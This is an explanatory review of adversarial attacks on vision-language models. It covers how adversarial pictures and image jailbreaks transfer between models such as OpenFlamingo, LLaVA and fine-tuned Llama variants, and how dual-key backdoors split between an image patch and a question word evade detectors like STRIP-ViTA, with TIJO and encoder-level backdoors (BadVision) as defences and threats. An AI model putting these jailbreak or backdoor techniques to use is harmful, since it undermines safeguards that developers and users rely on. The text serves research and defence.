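An adversarial picture made for one model can also degrade another model's captions. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which combine CLIP's image encoder with different language models. Pictures made for OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 on ordinary pictures to 25.5, and pictures made for LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Replacing the target's encoder with FARE raised the scores on these adversarial pictures to 108.8 for LLaVA and 75.7 for OpenFlamingo. However, this is a much easier test than attacking the robust model directly, because the attacker prepared the pictures on the original encoder.

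Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing an image encoder made no difference to whether image jailbreaks transferred. The most likely reason is that the two attacks had different goals. Any wrong caption lowered the score in the first test, whereas a jailbreak has to make the target model give useful answers to many harmful requests. In speech recognition too, attacks that cause mistakes transfer more easily than attacks that force a chosen sentence. Kapoor and colleagues also describe an attack that was prepared with an image model and succeeded against video models, and it too aimed to disrupt answers to ordinary questions.

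Schaeffer and colleagues did get jailbreaks to transfer between closely related models. They optimised a picture against one of four models built from identical parts and trained on overlapping data. The other three models' scores, which measured how harmful and helpful their answers were, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model's score reached about 87.5%. Transfer also weakened as a model's training continued, and a picture optimised after one pass through the training data had little effect after three. Optimising a picture against eight models closely related to a target brought the target's score near the maximum, with one exception. No picture transferred to a version whose projection had been trained separately first, even though all the versions started from the same parts.

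In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues explain such failures by contrasting attacks on inputs with attacks on internal representations. Their simplest example is a network with the output

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is an internal vector and w contains the weights of the last layer. A second network rotates both the internal vector and the weights, so its output is always the same. But if an attacker adds δ to the internal vector, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between them. Suppose the vector has 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, and Q is random. The best attack on the first network will on average have only about 1.2% as large an effect on the second, and is as likely to help it as to harm it.

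Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on several kinds of model. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks that changed the pictures usually transferred between them, but attacks that changed inner layers mostly didn't. They also attacked language models by putting 80 optimised vectors, rather than real words, before a request. These attacks didn't transfer between independently developed models, but they transferred well between 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, which had nearly identical internal representations.

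Gupta and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks against pairs of vision-language models from a family of 16. Success on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher when the models shared a language model. They then skipped the image encoder and the projection and altered the vectors that enter the language model. These altered vectors did transfer. The projections in different models had turned the same picture into very different vectors, so they concluded that the projection was preventing image jailbreaks from transferring.

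The experiment with altered vectors is better evidence for that conclusion than the formula. A picture is an input to the whole model, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, every altered picture would transfer between them. Calling a picture an attack on internal representations is an analogy, and it holds only because the models process unusual pictures differently. Gupta and colleagues also tested only models that attach an image encoder to a language model, not models trained on images and text from the start.

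Poor transfer is therefore weak protection, especially for a company that fine-tunes a public model. Some researchers argue that the internal representations of large models become more alike as the models grow, so this protection may also weaken over time.

### Triggers split between a picture and a question

An attacker can split a backdoor's trigger between input types. In a dual-key backdoor, a model that answers questions about pictures gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the picture contains a small patch and the question also contains a particular word.

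A backdoor that needs both a trigger word and an image patch is harder for STRIP-ViTA to detect, because STRIP-ViTA looks for answers that stay the same when the input changes. Suppose the word survives in half of the altered copies and the patch, independently, in 80%. Both survive in only 40%, so the answer will often change, much as it does for an ordinary input.

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, tested STRIP-ViTA on dual-key models that answer questions about pictures. At a 10% false-alarm rate, STRIP-ViTA missed 67% of triggered inputs when 30% of the words were replaced, 65% when half were replaced, and 77% when 70% were replaced. This is better than chance, since flagging 10% of inputs at random would miss 90%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed between 89% and 95%. Sur and colleagues report no STRIP-ViTA results for similar models with an undivided trigger, so part of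 the failure may be due to short questions or the large number of possible answers rather than the divided trigger.

Their own method, TIJO, inspects a model before anyone uses it. It searches for both halves of the trigger together:

minimise over t and v: average L(f(q + t, D(x) + v), a)

Here q is a question, t an added word, D(x) the output of an object detector for picture x, v a change to that output, and a an answer the attacker might want. TIJO repeats the search for every possible answer. If some combination of t and v produces the same answer to nearly every question, the loss becomes very low, which makes the model suspect.

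The search combines existing methods for text and pictures. It uses gradients to choose a replacement word, as HotFlip does. For pictures, Sur and colleagues first tried to reconstruct a patch, as Neural Cleanse does, but the object detector often missed a random patch, leaving no useful gradient. They therefore changed the detector's output for all 36 regions it finds in a picture. This change depends on how the model processes pictures, so it might not work for LLaVA.

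The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The picture triggers in the middle column are patches of a single colour.

| Detector | Trigger in the question | Trigger in the picture | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the last layer's weights | 61% | 53% | 60% |
| DBS, designed for text | 89% | Not applicable | 48% |
| Neural Cleanse, designed for images | Not applicable | 59% | 50% |
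| TABOR, designed for images | Not applicable | 98% | 48% |
| TIJO, searching text only | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| TIJO, searching pictures only | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| TIJO, searching both | 98% | 99% | 92% |

This comparison isolates the effect of splitting the trigger much better than the STRIP-ViTA test. TABOR and the single-channel versions of TIJO worked almost perfectly on triggers in their own channel but did badly when the trigger was split. Searching both channels restored most of the performance and only slightly worsened results on undivided triggers. The joint search's AUROC on split triggers was 97% for patches of a single colour but 86% for patches the attacker had optimised.

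Sur and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about TIJO might train a model so that its search doesn't find the trigger. TIJO also needs a list of possible answers, which is available for these models because their answers come from a fixed set. LLaVA generates free-form answers, so a defender would have to guess what kind of output the attacker wanted.

Researchers have begun to study defences for newer models. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes one for models that write captions and tests it on OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. The tests include dual-key triggers as well as local patches, blended patterns and geometric changes.

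TIJO assumes that the object detector is clean and that the attacker has tampered only with the part that answers questions. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack called BadVision that plants the backdoor in an image encoder, which developers may then reuse in many vision-language models. Checking only the later parts could miss the backdoor. Replacing an encoder without retraining the rest is convenient, but a company that installs someone else's robust encoder still has to check it for backdoors.
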